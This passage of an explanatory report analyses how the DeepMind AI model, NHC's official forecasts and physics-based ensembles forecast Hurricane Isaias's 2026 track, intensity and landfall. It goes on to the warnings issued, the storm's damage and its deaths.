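In the top row, the distances between members are 50, 50 and 100 kilometres. They average 67, and half of that is 33. The middle row has the same average distance from the truth but scores worse because its members all agree on the wrong place. Lowry describes the score as weighing track error together with how closely the members agree, but close agreement improves an ensemble's score only if its members are close to the truth.

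The score also reflects errors that the average track can hide. If half of a large ensemble puts landfall 100 kilometres too far west and half puts it 100 kilometres too far east, the average is exactly right, but every member is wrong by 100 kilometres. Two members picked at random are also 100 kilometres apart on average, so the score is 50.

The "fair" energy score corrects for the number of members in an ensemble. The ordinary score also pairs each member with itself, at a distance of zero, which lowers the average distance between members and makes the score worse, especially for small ensembles. The fair score leaves those pairs out. For Isaias the correction was probably tiny. If two members were typically 100 nautical miles apart, the ordinary score would have been worse by about 1.7 nautical miles for an ensemble of 30, 1 for an ensemble of 50 and 0.05 for an ensemble of 1,000. The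 physics-based ensembles had errors of well over 100 nautical miles, so ensemble size can't explain why they came last.

The measure may give DeepMind's networks some advantage, because they were trained to minimise a score of the same form. But like the CRPS, it rewards any ensemble that gives the true odds, which the physics-based centres also aim to do. HurriLab's landfall results, which use plain distances and hours, put the models in much the same order.

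### The place and time of landfall

HurriLab also graded the landfall forecasts. The DeepMind model came closest to the actual location and, more than three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day late.

The three-day result can be based on only a few forecasts. With runs every six hours, only two started between the storm's formation and the three-day mark, at 18:00 UTC on 6 October and 00:00 UTC on 7 October. HurriLab may also have counted runs from before the depression formed, if those runs already showed a storm that could be tracked.

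The DeepMind model's timing error of a few hours was about what its record would suggest, but judging by the timing, the physics-based ensembles did unusually badly. The DeepMind model's average three-day error in the 2025 Atlantic season was 67 nautical miles, which Isaias would cover in about four hours at its landfall speed of 19 mph (16.5 knots). The European physics-based model's average three-day error that year was 103 nautical miles, or about six hours of travel at the same speed, but for Isaias the European ensemble was late by four times that.

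Most of the physics-based ensembles' track error may have come from lateness rather than the westward shift. When Isaias reached Destin, a forecast storm that was a day late still had a day's travel left. That is 192 nautical miles at 8 knots, Isaias's speed early on 8 October, and nearly 400 at its landfall speed. A landfall at the eastern end of the Mississippi coast, 110 miles west of Destin, is a sideways error of 96 nautical miles. Combining 96 and 192 at right angles gives a track error of about 215 nautical miles. If the average three-day error is 90 nautical miles, that fits Lowry's "more than double", and so would the 192 from lateness alone.

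A forecast that gets the location of landfall right but the day wrong is also bad for planning an evacuation. The popular version of the story focuses on location, and on the models' disagreement over Louisiana and Florida.

The popular version is also vague about the DeepMind model's accuracy. Meszaros writes that it correctly predicted a strike on the western Panhandle. The Panhandle begins at the Alabama line, about 60 miles west of Destin, so a forecast could have missed by 60 miles and still fit that description. NHC's official track of early 8 October reached the coast only a few miles outside that area. HurriLab's finding that the DeepMind model was the closest is therefore more useful than Meszaros's statement that it was correct.

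### How far off was the official forecast?

Discussion 7, which the National Hurricane Center published at 09:00 UTC on 8 October, gives forecast positions twelve hours apart. Isaias made landfall at 01:30 UTC on 10 October, seven and a half hours after one of those positions. The point 62.5% of the way from that position to the next can therefore be compared with the landfall point that the agency announced that evening.

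| Position | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 18:00 UTC, 9 October | 28.4°N | 87.6°W |
| Forecast for 06:00 UTC, 10 October | 31.0°N | 87.6°W |
| Forecast at 01:30 UTC, by interpolation | 30.0°N | 87.6°W |
| Announced landfall, 01:30 UTC | 30.4°N | 86.5°W |

The straight-line interpolation should be safe here because the forecast storm was heading due north and barely changing speed. Before rounding, its interpolated latitude is 30.025°N. The error is then

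- north–south: 0.375° × 60 = 22.5 nautical miles too far south
- east–west: 1.1° × cos(30.2°) × 60 = 57 nautical miles too far west
- total: √(22.5² + 57²) ≈ 61 nautical miles

Since the forecast track ran due north, the east–west error is the cross-track error and the north–south error is the along-track error. NHC's timing was good. At its forecast speed of 13 knots, the storm would have reached the latitude of the actual landfall at about 03:15 UTC, less than two hours late. Nearly all of the error was cross-track, in the direction of the physics-based models' forecasts.

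The forecast cycle began at 06:00 UTC, so the lead time was 43.5 hours. The next table compares the error with several benchmarks, interpolating between the 36-hour and 48-hour figures that Cangialosi and colleagues report for the Atlantic.

| Track error or benchmark at 43.5 hours | Nautical miles |
|---|---|
| Official forecast for Isaias, early 8 October | 61 |
| Average official error, 2020–2024 | 54 |
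| Average official error, 2025 | 50 |
| Radius of NHC's forecast cone, 2026 | 57 |
| DeepMind model's average error, 2025 | 39 |
| Simple statistical forecast, average error, 2020–2024 | 184 |

The error was 14% larger than the 2020–2024 average, but this comparison is inexact because NHC rounds positions to a tenth of a degree. Rounding alone means the true error could be anywhere from 54 to 68 nautical miles, which is between average and about a quarter worse than average.

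The average error is a slightly generous standard, because a few very bad forecasts raise it and more than half of all forecasts do better. Another standard is the cone that NHC draws around its track, using circles sized to contain two-thirds of its official errors over the previous five years. This forecast's error was 61 nautical miles and the circle's radius was 57, which puts the forecast just inside the worst third by that measure. Destin was almost exactly on the cone's eastern edge, because the cone widens toward the north and the storm's forecast position was still a little south of the town.

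There are reasons to expect the track forecasts for Isaias to be more accurate than average. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the National Hurricane Center's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings are in effect, probably because aircraft are then collecting more data in and around the storm. Aircraft were in Isaias almost continuously that night. But the center also notes that errors can be larger in El Niño years, when more storms move into the mid-latitude westerlies, and Isaias was about to meet a trough in those winds.

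The best sign that Isaias was a difficult storm to forecast is that the physics-based ensembles had more than twice the average error. NHC's forecasters had a near-average error. They had given extra weight to the DeepMind average and to HCCA, and they probably would not have done so well by following the physics-based models. Still, their track was too far west, and more weight on the eastern forecasts would probably have improved it. Counting only the sideways error, any track that came ashore between the official one and about 85.4°W, near Cape San Blas, would have been closer to Destin than the official track was. If the DeepMind average was still east of the official track at that point, as it had been the day before, it almost certainly did better.

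Correcting for the recent bias in NHC's forecasts would not have prevented the miss. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its two-day forecasts were on average 23 nautical miles too far to the northeast, so a correction would have moved the Isaias track southwest, farther from Destin.

This is one of thirteen forecasts before landfall, and a different one would give a different error. It is useful to check because it came when the models were clearly split and the forecasters had written down how they were weighing them.

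### How firm are these results?

The observed positions are still preliminary. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) based the landfall position on radar and announced it within minutes. For its final grading, NHC uses the revised best track, which normally gives positions every six hours. It will therefore grade the forecasts for 18:00 UTC on 9 October and, if Isaias still counts as tropical by then, 06:00 UTC on 10 October. The 61-mile figure is for landfall, which came between those times.

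The best track is also deliberately smooth. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that it leaves out brief wobbles, so it can differ by 5 to 10 miles or more from the known position of a strong hurricane's eye. A revision of that size could turn a slightly worse-than-average official forecast into an average one, but it could not account for a gap of a hundred miles or more between groups of models, or for a full day's difference.

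A bigger limitation is that the forecasts are few and closely related. If the last position of Isaias that counts is the one for 06:00 UTC on 10 October, NHC can grade at most thirteen 12-hour forecasts, seven two-day forecasts and three three-day forecasts. The comparison of models for the 2025 Atlantic season used 103 three-day forecasts. Isaias's forecasts also aren't separate tests, because a model that moves a storm too slowly on Tuesday night will probably do the same on Wednesday morning. The 1,000 ensemble members don't help with this, because they all describe one storm. HurriLab's scores are good evidence of which models did best on Isaias, but not of how often that order would repeat.

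Landfall error can be measured only for ensemble members whose storms reach the coast. The average leaves out members whose storms dissipate over the Gulf, so a model that weakens storms too readily can look more accurate than it is. If this affected the comparison, it probably helped the physics-based ensembles, since their storms were weaker.

Hogsett co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and his earlier work also gave him a professional stake in how well the DeepMind model did. Before he started HurriLab in June 2026, he oversaw the transfer of new science and technology from research into forecasting, according to the National Hurricane Center's staff biography, *Wallace Hogsett, Ph.D* (2026). According to HurriLab's website, he led the integration of an AI forecast model at NOAA. His commercial interest is less direct, because HurriLab sells analysis of many data sources and model outputs and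 does not depend on one model being the best.

Such an interest is unlikely to explain this result. Hogsett could choose the measure and which ensembles to include, but the forecasts already existed, and a 24-hour delay does not depend on the scoring method. Discussion 7, issued well before landfall, also put the AI tracks to the east. An outside check would still be useful, particularly on the size of the DeepMind model's lead over the other AI ensembles, which could depend more on the choice of measure.

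Hogsett told Lowry that forecasting seems to be seeing "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades". Isaias alone can't support such a broad conclusion, and the model's results over whole seasons are better evidence for it.

### The season figures after Isaias

Lowry's newsletter of 16 October also reported updated figures from James Franklin. The DeepMind model still had lower track errors than NHC's official forecasts across all 2026 storms so far in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. These figures, too, were preliminary.

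Isaias can have had very little effect on the model's measured lead. The most striking of Franklin's September figures was a five-day error up to 30% lower than NHC's. Isaias did not last long enough for NHC to grade any four-day or five-day forecasts, so it added nothing to that result. At three days, it added at most three forecasts to a sample mostly from the Pacific, where NOAA reports an above-average season.

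Franklin's pooled figures are evidence that the model was accurate over many storms in 2026, mostly far from the Gulf. HurriLab's analysis shows that it was also the most accurate ensemble for Isaias, the one hurricane that struck the US mainland. Isaias would count for more in an Atlantic-only comparison, because few of the year's other Atlantic storms lasted long.

NHC will probably publish its own comparison in the spring of 2027, since its report on the 2025 season is dated 30 March 2026. If NHC uses the same method for 2026, it will give comparable figures for the DeepMind average, HCCA and the official forecast, which HurriLab's ranking of ensembles does not.

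## How well was the hurricane's strength forecast?

NHC's official forecasts were roughly right about Isaias's strength. On 8 October they predicted that the storm would peak near 110 mph and weaken before landfall. It peaked at 120 mph and came ashore at 105 mph. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the DeepMind model did less well on intensity than NHC's blended forecast. The article gives no figures for this comparison, and in Lowry's account, HurriLab graded only the track and the landfall.

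### The official forecast and the reported winds

Before dawn on 7 October, when Isaias had winds of 35 knots, NHC predicted that they would reach about 95 knots in two days. The winds increased by 35 knots in the next 24 hours, enough to count as rapid intensification. On the morning of 9 October they were 95 knots (110 mph), according to advisory text in Zoom Earth's *Major Hurricane Isaias LIVE Tracker, Updates & Forecast* (2026). This was a very good forecast, given that NHC's two-day intensity forecasts had an average error of about 13 knots in the 2025 Atlantic season.

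In Discussion 7, early on 8 October, the National Hurricane Center predicted winds of 85 knots for that afternoon, 95 knots for 06:00 UTC on 9 October and 90 knots for 18:00 UTC. The table compares this forecast with the winds reported on the last day. The 100-knot figure comes from WFTV's *Hurricane Isaias nears Florida Panhandle as a 115 mph Category 3 storm* (2026).

| Time, UTC | Forecast of early 8 October, knots | Reported wind, knots |
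|---|---|---|
| 12:20, 9 October (peak) | about 92, by interpolation | 105 |
| About 21:40, 9 October | below 90 | 100 |
| 01:30, 10 October (landfall) | below 90 | 90 |

NHC's forecast peak was 10 knots too low and about six hours too early. The forecast kept Isaias just below Category 3, so the 10-knot error put the peak in the wrong category. NHC did not publish a forecast strength for the moment of landfall. Its next figure, 55 knots at 06:00 UTC on 10 October, is for a storm already inland. If the forecast implied 75 to 90 knots at the coast, it was at most 15 knots too low there and may have been almost exact.

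### Why Isaias strengthened and then weakened

Warm water, moist air and an increasingly upright core helped Isaias strengthen. In an upright storm, the heat from condensing vapour collects above the surface centre and lowers the pressure there. On the morning of 9 October, the hurricane passed over a warm-core ring, a patch of deep warm water that had broken away from the Gulf's Loop Current. Lowry wrote that the ring was giving Isaias "a second wind". The depth of the warm water matters because a hurricane's winds stir up water from below, and where the warm layer is shallow, this soon cools the surface that supplies the storm's energy.

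Wind shear worked against this, and NHC expected it to rise from about 20 knots to 40 or 50 before landfall. Besides tilting a storm, shear mixes drier air from outside into its core. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-ML*, describe this process with a simplified hurricane model called FAST, which treats the storm as a heat engine. FAST keeps track of two quantities, the wind speed v and the moisture of the core m, which runs from 0 to 1. The moisture changes at a rate proportional to

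(1 − m) × v − χ × S × m

where S is the shear and χ measures how dry the surrounding air is compared with the supply of heat and moisture from the sea. The first term is the moistening of the core by the storm's own winds, and the second is the drying by shear. The two balance when

m = v / (v + χS)

The storm's energy supply is proportional to m³, the cube of the core's moisture, so a modest drying has a large effect. If the core's moisture is 0.9 and the shear doubles, as NHC expected over Isaias, the equilibrium moisture at the same wind speed falls to 0.82, which cuts the energy supply by about a quarter. The core takes time to dry, so the weakening lags behind the shear.

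Stronger winds also keep the core moister, so strong storms resist shear better than weak ones. Near a tipping point, one storm can therefore intensify rapidly while another that started out almost the same decays. Isaias may have been close to such a point early on 8 October, when its eyewall kept appearing and disappearing. The National Hurricane Center called the intensity forecast "somewhat tricky" that morning.

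The shear weakened Isaias, but later than NHC had expected. Its winds fell by only 5 mph in the nine hours after the peak and by another 10 mph in the last four hours before landfall.

### Did the DeepMind model do worse than NHC?

The surviving forecasts don't show at what point the DeepMind model began to underestimate the hurricane's strength. The official forecast in Discussion 7 was close to the DeepMind model's GDMI forecast for the first day, so both probably missed the peak by about the same amount. Most other models forecast less wind and would have missed it by more.

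The DeepMind runs from the morning of landfall forecast that the storm would stay near its peak until the last few hours, which was roughly right. At least one version of HAFS did worse, forecasting winds of 140 mph, 20 mph above the strongest reported.

Brennan's comparison may rest on other forecasts, perhaps those from 6 or 7 October, for which GDMI's figures are unknown. The gap could also be small. With so few forecasts to compare, one or two poor ones could have made the DeepMind model less accurate on average. Brennan is judging NHC's own product, but NHC has the data, and there is no good reason to doubt the ranking.

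HCCA, the blend with the most accurate forecast, may have included the DeepMind model. Dan Brown, the head of NHC's forecasting operations, said that NHC added the model to some of its track and intensity consensus aids in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report. Brown didn't say which aids, but this makes it more likely that HCCA was one of them. If so, the result partly shows that the DeepMind forecast improved when NHC combined it with others. Brown said the AI models "performed quite well for track" for Isaias, and he named the DeepMind model and HCCA among the best aids for both track and intensity.

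Over a larger number of storms, NHC and the DeepMind model have forecast strength about equally well. They were already level in Franklin's figures up to 6 September 2026, which mostly covered Pacific storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, noted that the model was doing especially well against HAFS.

For 2025, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, compared FNV3, the DeepMind model's live version that year, with NHC's official forecasts. These are the average errors in knots, over lead times from 12 hours to as much as seven days:

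| Storms in 2025 | DeepMind model | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic and eastern Pacific together | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Atlantic | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Rapid intensification, both oceans | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The comparison slightly favours the DeepMind model, because Allen and colleagues used its forecasts as they came out, which was too late for NHC's deadline. The year was also hard for forecasters. *New Publication*, a summary of the verification report by the research institute CIRA, says that NHC's intensity forecasts suffered in a season with three Category 5 hurricanes.

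The rapid intensification row best fits Isaias, and in those cases the official forecasts did better by an average of almost 4 knots. This is consistent with Brennan's statement, but there are few such cases, so the averages are uncertain.

### Why strength is harder than track for AI models

A coarse grid captures the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane but blurs the eyewall. ERA5 also blurs the eyewall, so even a network that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will forecast hurricanes that are too weak.

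ECMWF's AI model is an extreme case. Allen and colleagues found that its single-run forecasts for 2025 underestimated winds by an average of 29 knots worldwide. In their three examples, including Category 5 Hurricane Melissa, the model never forecast anything stronger than a tropical storm. They blame the coarse grid and a training method that favours an average of the possible outcomes.

The DeepMind model avoids much of this by learning storm winds separately, from the archive of observed storms. Its inputs still leave out some of what mattered for Isaias. They include sea surface temperature but not the depth of the warm water, so the network had no direct information about the warm-core ring. GDMI's later adjustment for the storm's observed strength adds only one number, which provides little information about whether an eyewall is forming. In the eNCA report, Brown says human specialists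 still matter partly because an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure.

GDMI has a further problem because it is an average. In this invented example, every member predicts a peak of 105 knots, but at a different time:

| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 105 | 90 | 75 |
| Member 2 | 90 | 105 | 90 |
| Member 3 | 75 | 90 | 105 |
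| Average | 90 | 95 | 90 |

The ensemble average never exceeds 95 knots. It may still have the smallest typical error at any given hour, but it is a poor guide to the storm's peak strength. Averages of physics-based ensembles have the same problem, which forecasters can avoid by looking at each member's peak.

### The weak-wind bias in two DeepMind models

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used AI models trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they compared two DeepMind models, an FGN and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each forecast ran for 15 days and began at least 12 hours before the storm's first wind report, and those in the 2025 test had 49 members.

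Every 12 hours, the researchers took the strongest wind near the storm's observed track in each member and averaged those maximums. They compared the result with ECMWF's estimate of the actual weather at that time. Both DeepMind models were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the estimate. The individual members were too weak even before averaging, because the researchers took each member's maximum first. Both models probably fell even further short of the real storms, since ECMWF's estimate is also a gridded map that blurs the eyewall.

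Both models were trained last on ECMWF's operational data, in which storms are stronger than in ERA5, yet the winds they forecast were closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training still influences the forecasts, but they note that the resemblance to ERA5 doesn't prove this is the cause.

The same FGN was very good at predicting where storms would be. For about 90% of the 41 storms that the researchers could score, it gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. Its stronger winds also went with lower central pressure, much as they should, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's data. This is further evidence that a network trained on single-point scores can produce coherent storms, even if they are too weak.

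None of this tests the forecasts that NHC received for Isaias. Chalumeau and colleagues took the FGN forecasts from the archive of WeatherNext 2, the general weather model, and read the wind from its weather maps. GDMI takes its wind from the separate storm maps of WeatherNext Cyclones. Descriptions of that model differ. Alet told AFP that Google has no hurricane-specific model, only its everyday weather model pushed to its limits, while Allen and colleagues call FNV3 a bespoke model trained for tropical cyclones. Both are partly right, because it is a global weather model with extra outputs trained on storms. Chalumeau and colleagues did not test those extra outputs.

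Allen and colleagues tested FNV3's wind forecasts and found a much smaller bias. The forecast winds were too weak by an average of 3.6 knots in the Atlantic in 2025 and 5.3 knots in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasts were too strong by less than a knot in both basins. A bias of 4 knots would explain less than half of a 10-knot error at Isaias's peak.

During rapid intensification, FNV3's forecasts were too weak by 23 knots and NHC's by almost 20. Part of that error comes from how researchers choose the cases. If a forecaster correctly gives a storm a one-in-four chance of intensifying rapidly, the average forecast will be well below the storm's actual strength whenever it does, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast will look too weak if researchers score only those cases.

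### Two attempts at a correction

AIFS-TC is the correction that ECMWF introduced in August 2026 for the single run of its AI model. It leaves the weather forecast alone and adds a learned amount to the storm's wind:

corrected wind = forecast wind + 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B

A is the average correction from five sets of decision trees, which use 112 measures of the storm and its surroundings. B is the average from five neural networks that also use the forecast winds, temperature and humidity around the storm. Allen and colleagues trained both on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested them on storms from 2025. The average error worldwide fell from 28.9 to 10.8 knots, statistically indistinguishable from FNV3's 10.2, and the bias shrank to −1.9 knots. During rapid intensification, the error fell from 71 to 21 knots.

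An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours under the direction of one scientist. The result suggests that the coarse forecast still contains much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, even though the wind speed it gives is far too low. AIFS-TC doesn't use satellite images or data on the heat stored below the sea surface, and Allen and colleagues expect adding them would help.

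Xiao and colleagues' FAST-ML keeps FAST's physical equations and uses a neural network to estimate only the shear S and the dryness χ from the surrounding weather. Compared with the original FAST, it reduced the ensemble's CRPS by about 31% at 60 hours and nearly halved the share of rapid-intensification forecasts that were false alarms. FAST-ML needs a track from another model, and forecasters could in principle use DeepMind's.

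For selected storms, FAST-ML's 100-member intensity forecasts were comparable to FNV3's. But those runs used ERA5 for the weather around the storm, so their inputs included the shear that actually occurred. For Isaias, the timing of the shear was one of the main things forecasters had to predict.

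## How much warning did people have, and what damage did Isaias do?

The area around Destin came under a hurricane watch 58.5 hours before landfall and a hurricane warning 46.5 hours before. Isaias killed at least nine people in three US states, cut power to more than 800,000 customers and caused more than $2 billion in damage. The better track forecasts probably helped NHC warn the right stretch of coast early, but there is no direct evidence so far that they saved lives or money.

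### From the first watch to landfall

A hurricane warning is more serious than a watch because it means NHC expects hurricane conditions somewhere in the area. NHC typically issues a watch 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds and a warning 36 hours before, because those winds make it difficult or dangerous to prepare outdoors.

At 4 a.m. Central time on Wednesday 7 October, the National Hurricane Center had no coastal watches or warnings in force but expected to issue hurricane watches later that day. It issued the first watches at 10 a.m. Its *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 6* (2026) replaced most of them with warnings at 10 p.m., when Isaias was still officially a tropical storm.

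| Central time | Hours before landfall | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October, 4 p.m. | 76.5 | First NHC advisory |
| Wednesday 7 October, 4 a.m. | 64.5 | No watches or warnings in force |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | 58.5 | Hurricane watch for the Destin area |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | 51.5 | State of emergency in Okaloosa County, which includes Destin |
| Wednesday, 10 p.m. | 46.5 | Hurricane warning for the Destin area |
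| Friday 9 October, about 5 a.m. | 15 | Evacuation orders already in place around Navarre Beach |
| Friday, 8:30 p.m. | 0 | Landfall |

People had less time to prepare than these figures suggest. On Wednesday morning, the National Hurricane Center said that tropical storm conditions could begin around midday on Friday. The watch came 50 hours before then and the warning 38 hours before, both slightly earlier than NHC's usual intervals. The warning also came late in the evening, so someone who first heard of it at 7 a.m. on Thursday had about 29 hours left.

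The alerts covered most of the coast from southeastern Louisiana to Florida's Big Bend, but at different levels. The surge figures in the next table are NHC's Wednesday night forecasts of how deep the water could get above normally dry ground.

| Stretch of coast, west to east | Wind alert, 10 a.m. | Wind alert, 10 p.m. | Surge forecast, feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeastern Louisiana to Bay St. Louis, Mississippi | Tropical storm watch | Tropical storm warning | 3–5 east of the mouth of the Mississippi |
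| Bay St. Louis to Ocean Springs, Mississippi | Hurricane watch | Tropical storm warning | 3–5 |
| Ocean Springs to the Bay–Gulf county line, Florida | Hurricane watch | Hurricane warning | 5–7 |
| Bay–Gulf county line to Indian Pass | Hurricane watch | Tropical storm warning | 5–7 |
| Indian Pass to the Aucilla River | Tropical storm watch | Tropical storm warning | 4–6 |
| Aucilla River to Yankeetown | None | None | 4–6 as far as the Steinhatchee River, then 2–4 |

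The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued separate alerts for storm surge, the seawater that a storm's winds push ashore. On Wednesday morning a surge watch covered the coast from the mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, and that night NHC raised it to a warning as far east as the Steinhatchee River. The surge and hurricane warnings were both still in force when NHC published Discussion 7 early on Thursday.

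Okaloosa County declared a state of emergency at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, seven hours after the first watch and five hours before the warning (Crestview News Bulletin, *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias*, 2026).

It is less clear when evacuations began. On Friday morning, WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) reported that orders covered much of the area around Navarre Beach, about 20 miles west of Destin, and that some homeowners were leaving and others had decided to stay. The same day, Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026) described evacuations and open shelters across the region. Residents would have had a full day to leave if the orders came on Thursday morning, but only a few hours if they came on Friday morning.

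### Wind, water and power cuts

At landfall, the National Hurricane Center reported gusts of 116 mph near Santa Rosa Sound and 100 mph near Pensacola, about 40 miles west of the storm's centre. The sustained wind near Pensacola was only 63 mph. A later report, Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Hurricane Isaias On Land, Moving North* (2026), gave Pensacola's highest gust as 102 mph.

A gauge at Panama City Beach, about 40 miles east of the landfall, measured water 5.6 feet above the average of each day's highest tide. Ground that normally stays just dry would be under roughly that much water. The measurement was within the 5 to 7 feet that NHC had forecast for that part of the coast two days earlier, though a single gauge may have missed the highest surge.

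Flooding and wind damage extended well beyond Destin. A photograph in *At least 4 deaths attributed to Isaias* (Chappell, 2026) shows an overturned truck in a flooded car park at Tiger Point, a little over 30 miles west of landfall. Isaias also produced around two dozen tornadoes. As the storm came ashore, *Isaias makes landfall near Destin, widespread impacts continue* (Sans, 2026) warned of damaging winds, tornadoes and flash floods through the weekend from the Southeast into the Mid-Atlantic states.

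The power cuts grew as the storm moved inland. Soon after landfall, an early version of AccuWeather's *LIVE* (2026), a running news page from the private American forecasting company, reported more than 500,000 customers without electricity in Florida and Alabama. By the afternoon of 10 October, AccuWeather had raised the figure to more than 800,000 across Florida, Alabama and Georgia. One customer is usually a household or business, so the number of people affected was probably well over a million. More than 390,000 customers still had no power on the morning of 11 October, according to Chappell.

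WFTV's *Hurricane Isaias death toll rises in Florida* (2026) reported on 14 October that Florida's emergency managers had carried out more than 600 rescue missions. Crews were still clearing trees from blocked roads, and the state was helping to remove debris in Holmes County, which is inland on the Alabama border.

By early December, estimates of the total damage exceeded $2 billion, more than half of the losses from all of the year's Atlantic storms. This figure is a preliminary minimum.

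### The deaths

The reported death toll rose over several days. NPR's *At least 2 deaths attributed to Isaias* (2026) confirmed the first two on 10 October, one in Florida and one in Alabama. By that night, *Isaias blamed for 4 deaths as weakened storm continues moving inland* (Miller, 2026) put the total at four, two in each state. Reports on 12 October added a death in South Carolina, and two days later WFTV raised Florida's count to six. That makes six deaths in Florida, two in Alabama and one in South Carolina.

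In at least three of the nine cases, a tree fell on a home. The first was in Escambia County, at the western end of the Florida Panhandle, where rescuers found a person pinned under a large tree shortly before 9 p.m. on Friday. The other two were in Birmingham, Alabama, more than 200 miles north of Destin, and in Greenwood County, South Carolina, about 360 miles northeast of Destin.

A more accurate landfall point probably would not have prevented these three deaths. Escambia County had been under a hurricane warning for almost two days. Birmingham and Greenwood County were far outside the coastal warnings, and people there needed to know how strong the wind would be and which trees were likely to fall. A more accurate landfall point might have prevented some of the other six deaths if investigators established that people drowned in places they could have left.

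### What if NHC had expected a Louisiana landfall?

A forecast centred on southeastern Louisiana would have made the Mississippi delta, the New Orleans area and the Mississippi coast the priority. But NHC issued lower alerts and surge forecasts for southeastern Louisiana than for Alabama or the western Panhandle, so people in Louisiana had less reason to prepare for a hurricane that ended up well to their east.

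Destin's position in the warning area suggests what a Louisiana forecast would have meant for the Panhandle. The hurricane warning covered about 210 miles of coast. The official forecast that night put landfall near the Alabama–Florida border, so the warning extended roughly 75 miles west of that point and 135 miles east. Because the warning extended farther east, Destin was still well inside it even though the forecast track was 65 miles too far west.

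If NHC had drawn a warning of the same shape around a landfall at 89.0°W, near southeastern Louisiana, its eastern end would have been at about 86.8°W. Destin would have been about 17 miles outside it, probably with only a tropical storm warning. Around a landfall at the Mississippi–Alabama border, the same warning would have extended about 18 miles past Destin. The difference between the models could therefore have changed Destin's warning, but only if NHC had followed the westernmost forecasts.

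The forecast landfall time could have mattered more than the forecast location. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day late, and NHC times its alerts by when it expects the winds to arrive. If NHC had used a forecast that was 24 hours late and issued its alerts the same number of hours before the expected winds, Destin would have had its watch 34.5 hours before landfall and its warning 22.5 hours before. The warning would have come at 10 p.m. on Thursday, with tropical-storm-force winds possible by midday Friday, so many people would have had only Friday morning to prepare.

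NHC would probably not have done so badly even without the AI models. Its first advisory predicted that the storm would approach the coast on Friday, and its third forecast took the track near Mobile, well east of Louisiana. Forecasters would also have noticed if the storm was moving faster than forecast. But those early advisories may have drawn on the DeepMind model, so they don't show what NHC would have predicted without it.

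The clearest sign that the AI forecasts affected a decision is EconoTimes' report that the eastern forecasts influenced the first coastal watches. Okaloosa County declared an emergency later the same day. That timing is consistent with the models influencing the county through NHC's watch, but the county might have acted anyway, since every forecast by then showed a strengthening storm heading for the northern Gulf coast.

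Beyond that, the evidence does not connect the DeepMind model to any particular evacuation order, life saved or reduction in costs. The model may still have had an effect, since storm bulletins and news reports from the first week would be unlikely to show one. To find out, researchers would need the times of the evacuation orders, officials' stated reasons for them, surveys of when and why residents left, and a credible estimate of what NHC would have forecast without the model.

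The money saved is probably small compared with the $2 billion in damage, because two days is enough time to move people, vehicles and boats but not houses or power lines. Most of that damage would probably have happened under any forecast. The forecast may also have saved money in places that didn't have to prepare, such as Louisiana, where businesses stayed open, but damage estimates don't count those savings.

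### Hazards far from the centre

NHC's forecast cone does not show how far dangerous weather extends from a storm's centre. This was a particular problem with Isaias because its worst weather was mostly on its eastern side. On 7 October, Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Florida Panhandle Now Under An Official Hurricane Watch* (2026) warned of coastal effects hundreds of miles outside the cone. The surge watch reached Yankeetown, about 300 miles east of the landfall point then officially forecast, and the station advised people farther south, around Tampa Bay, to prepare for rough surf and high tides.

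The rain forecasts hardly depended on the landfall point. Both before and after moving its track east on 7 October, NHC predicted 3 to 6 inches from far southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle, with up to 10 inches in places. That night it raised only the upper end of the main range, to 7 inches. The forecast for the inland Southeast, as far north as the Tennessee Valley and the Carolinas, stayed at 1 to 3 inches. Some of the flooding came before the storm formed, when the disturbance that became Isaias combined with a cold front over the Mexican states of Tamaulipas and Veracruz.

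Even a perfect track forecast would have left a long stretch of coast to warn. As a rough rule,

length of coast to warn = width of the dangerous zone + 2 × allowance for track error

At landfall, the dangerous zone stretched about 80 miles, at least from Pensacola, where there was a 100 mph gust nearby, to Panama City Beach, which had a 5.6-foot surge. A reasonable allowance for track error is 66 miles, the radius of NHC's cone at a lead time of 43.5 hours. Adding that at each end of the zone gives a warning 212 miles long, close to the actual 210, though NHC does not use this formula and the close match is partly luck. In 2025, the DeepMind model's track error at this lead time was roughly a fifth smaller than the official forecast's. Reducing the allowance by a fifth would shorten the warning by only 26 miles, or about an eighth.

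Surge is the main exception, because west of the centre the wind tends to push water away from a south-facing coast. Early on 8 October the official track had Isaias coming ashore just east of Mobile Bay, and NHC had forecast a surge of 5 to 7 feet in the bay. Isaias came ashore about 90 miles east of the bay's entrance, so the surge in the bay was probably much smaller. With a reliable forecast of a Destin landfall, people around the bay could have skipped some of their preparations, but NHC could have safely lowered the surge forecast only if it had been confident that the storm would not turn back toward Alabama.

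## What did meteorologists conclude, and what worried them?

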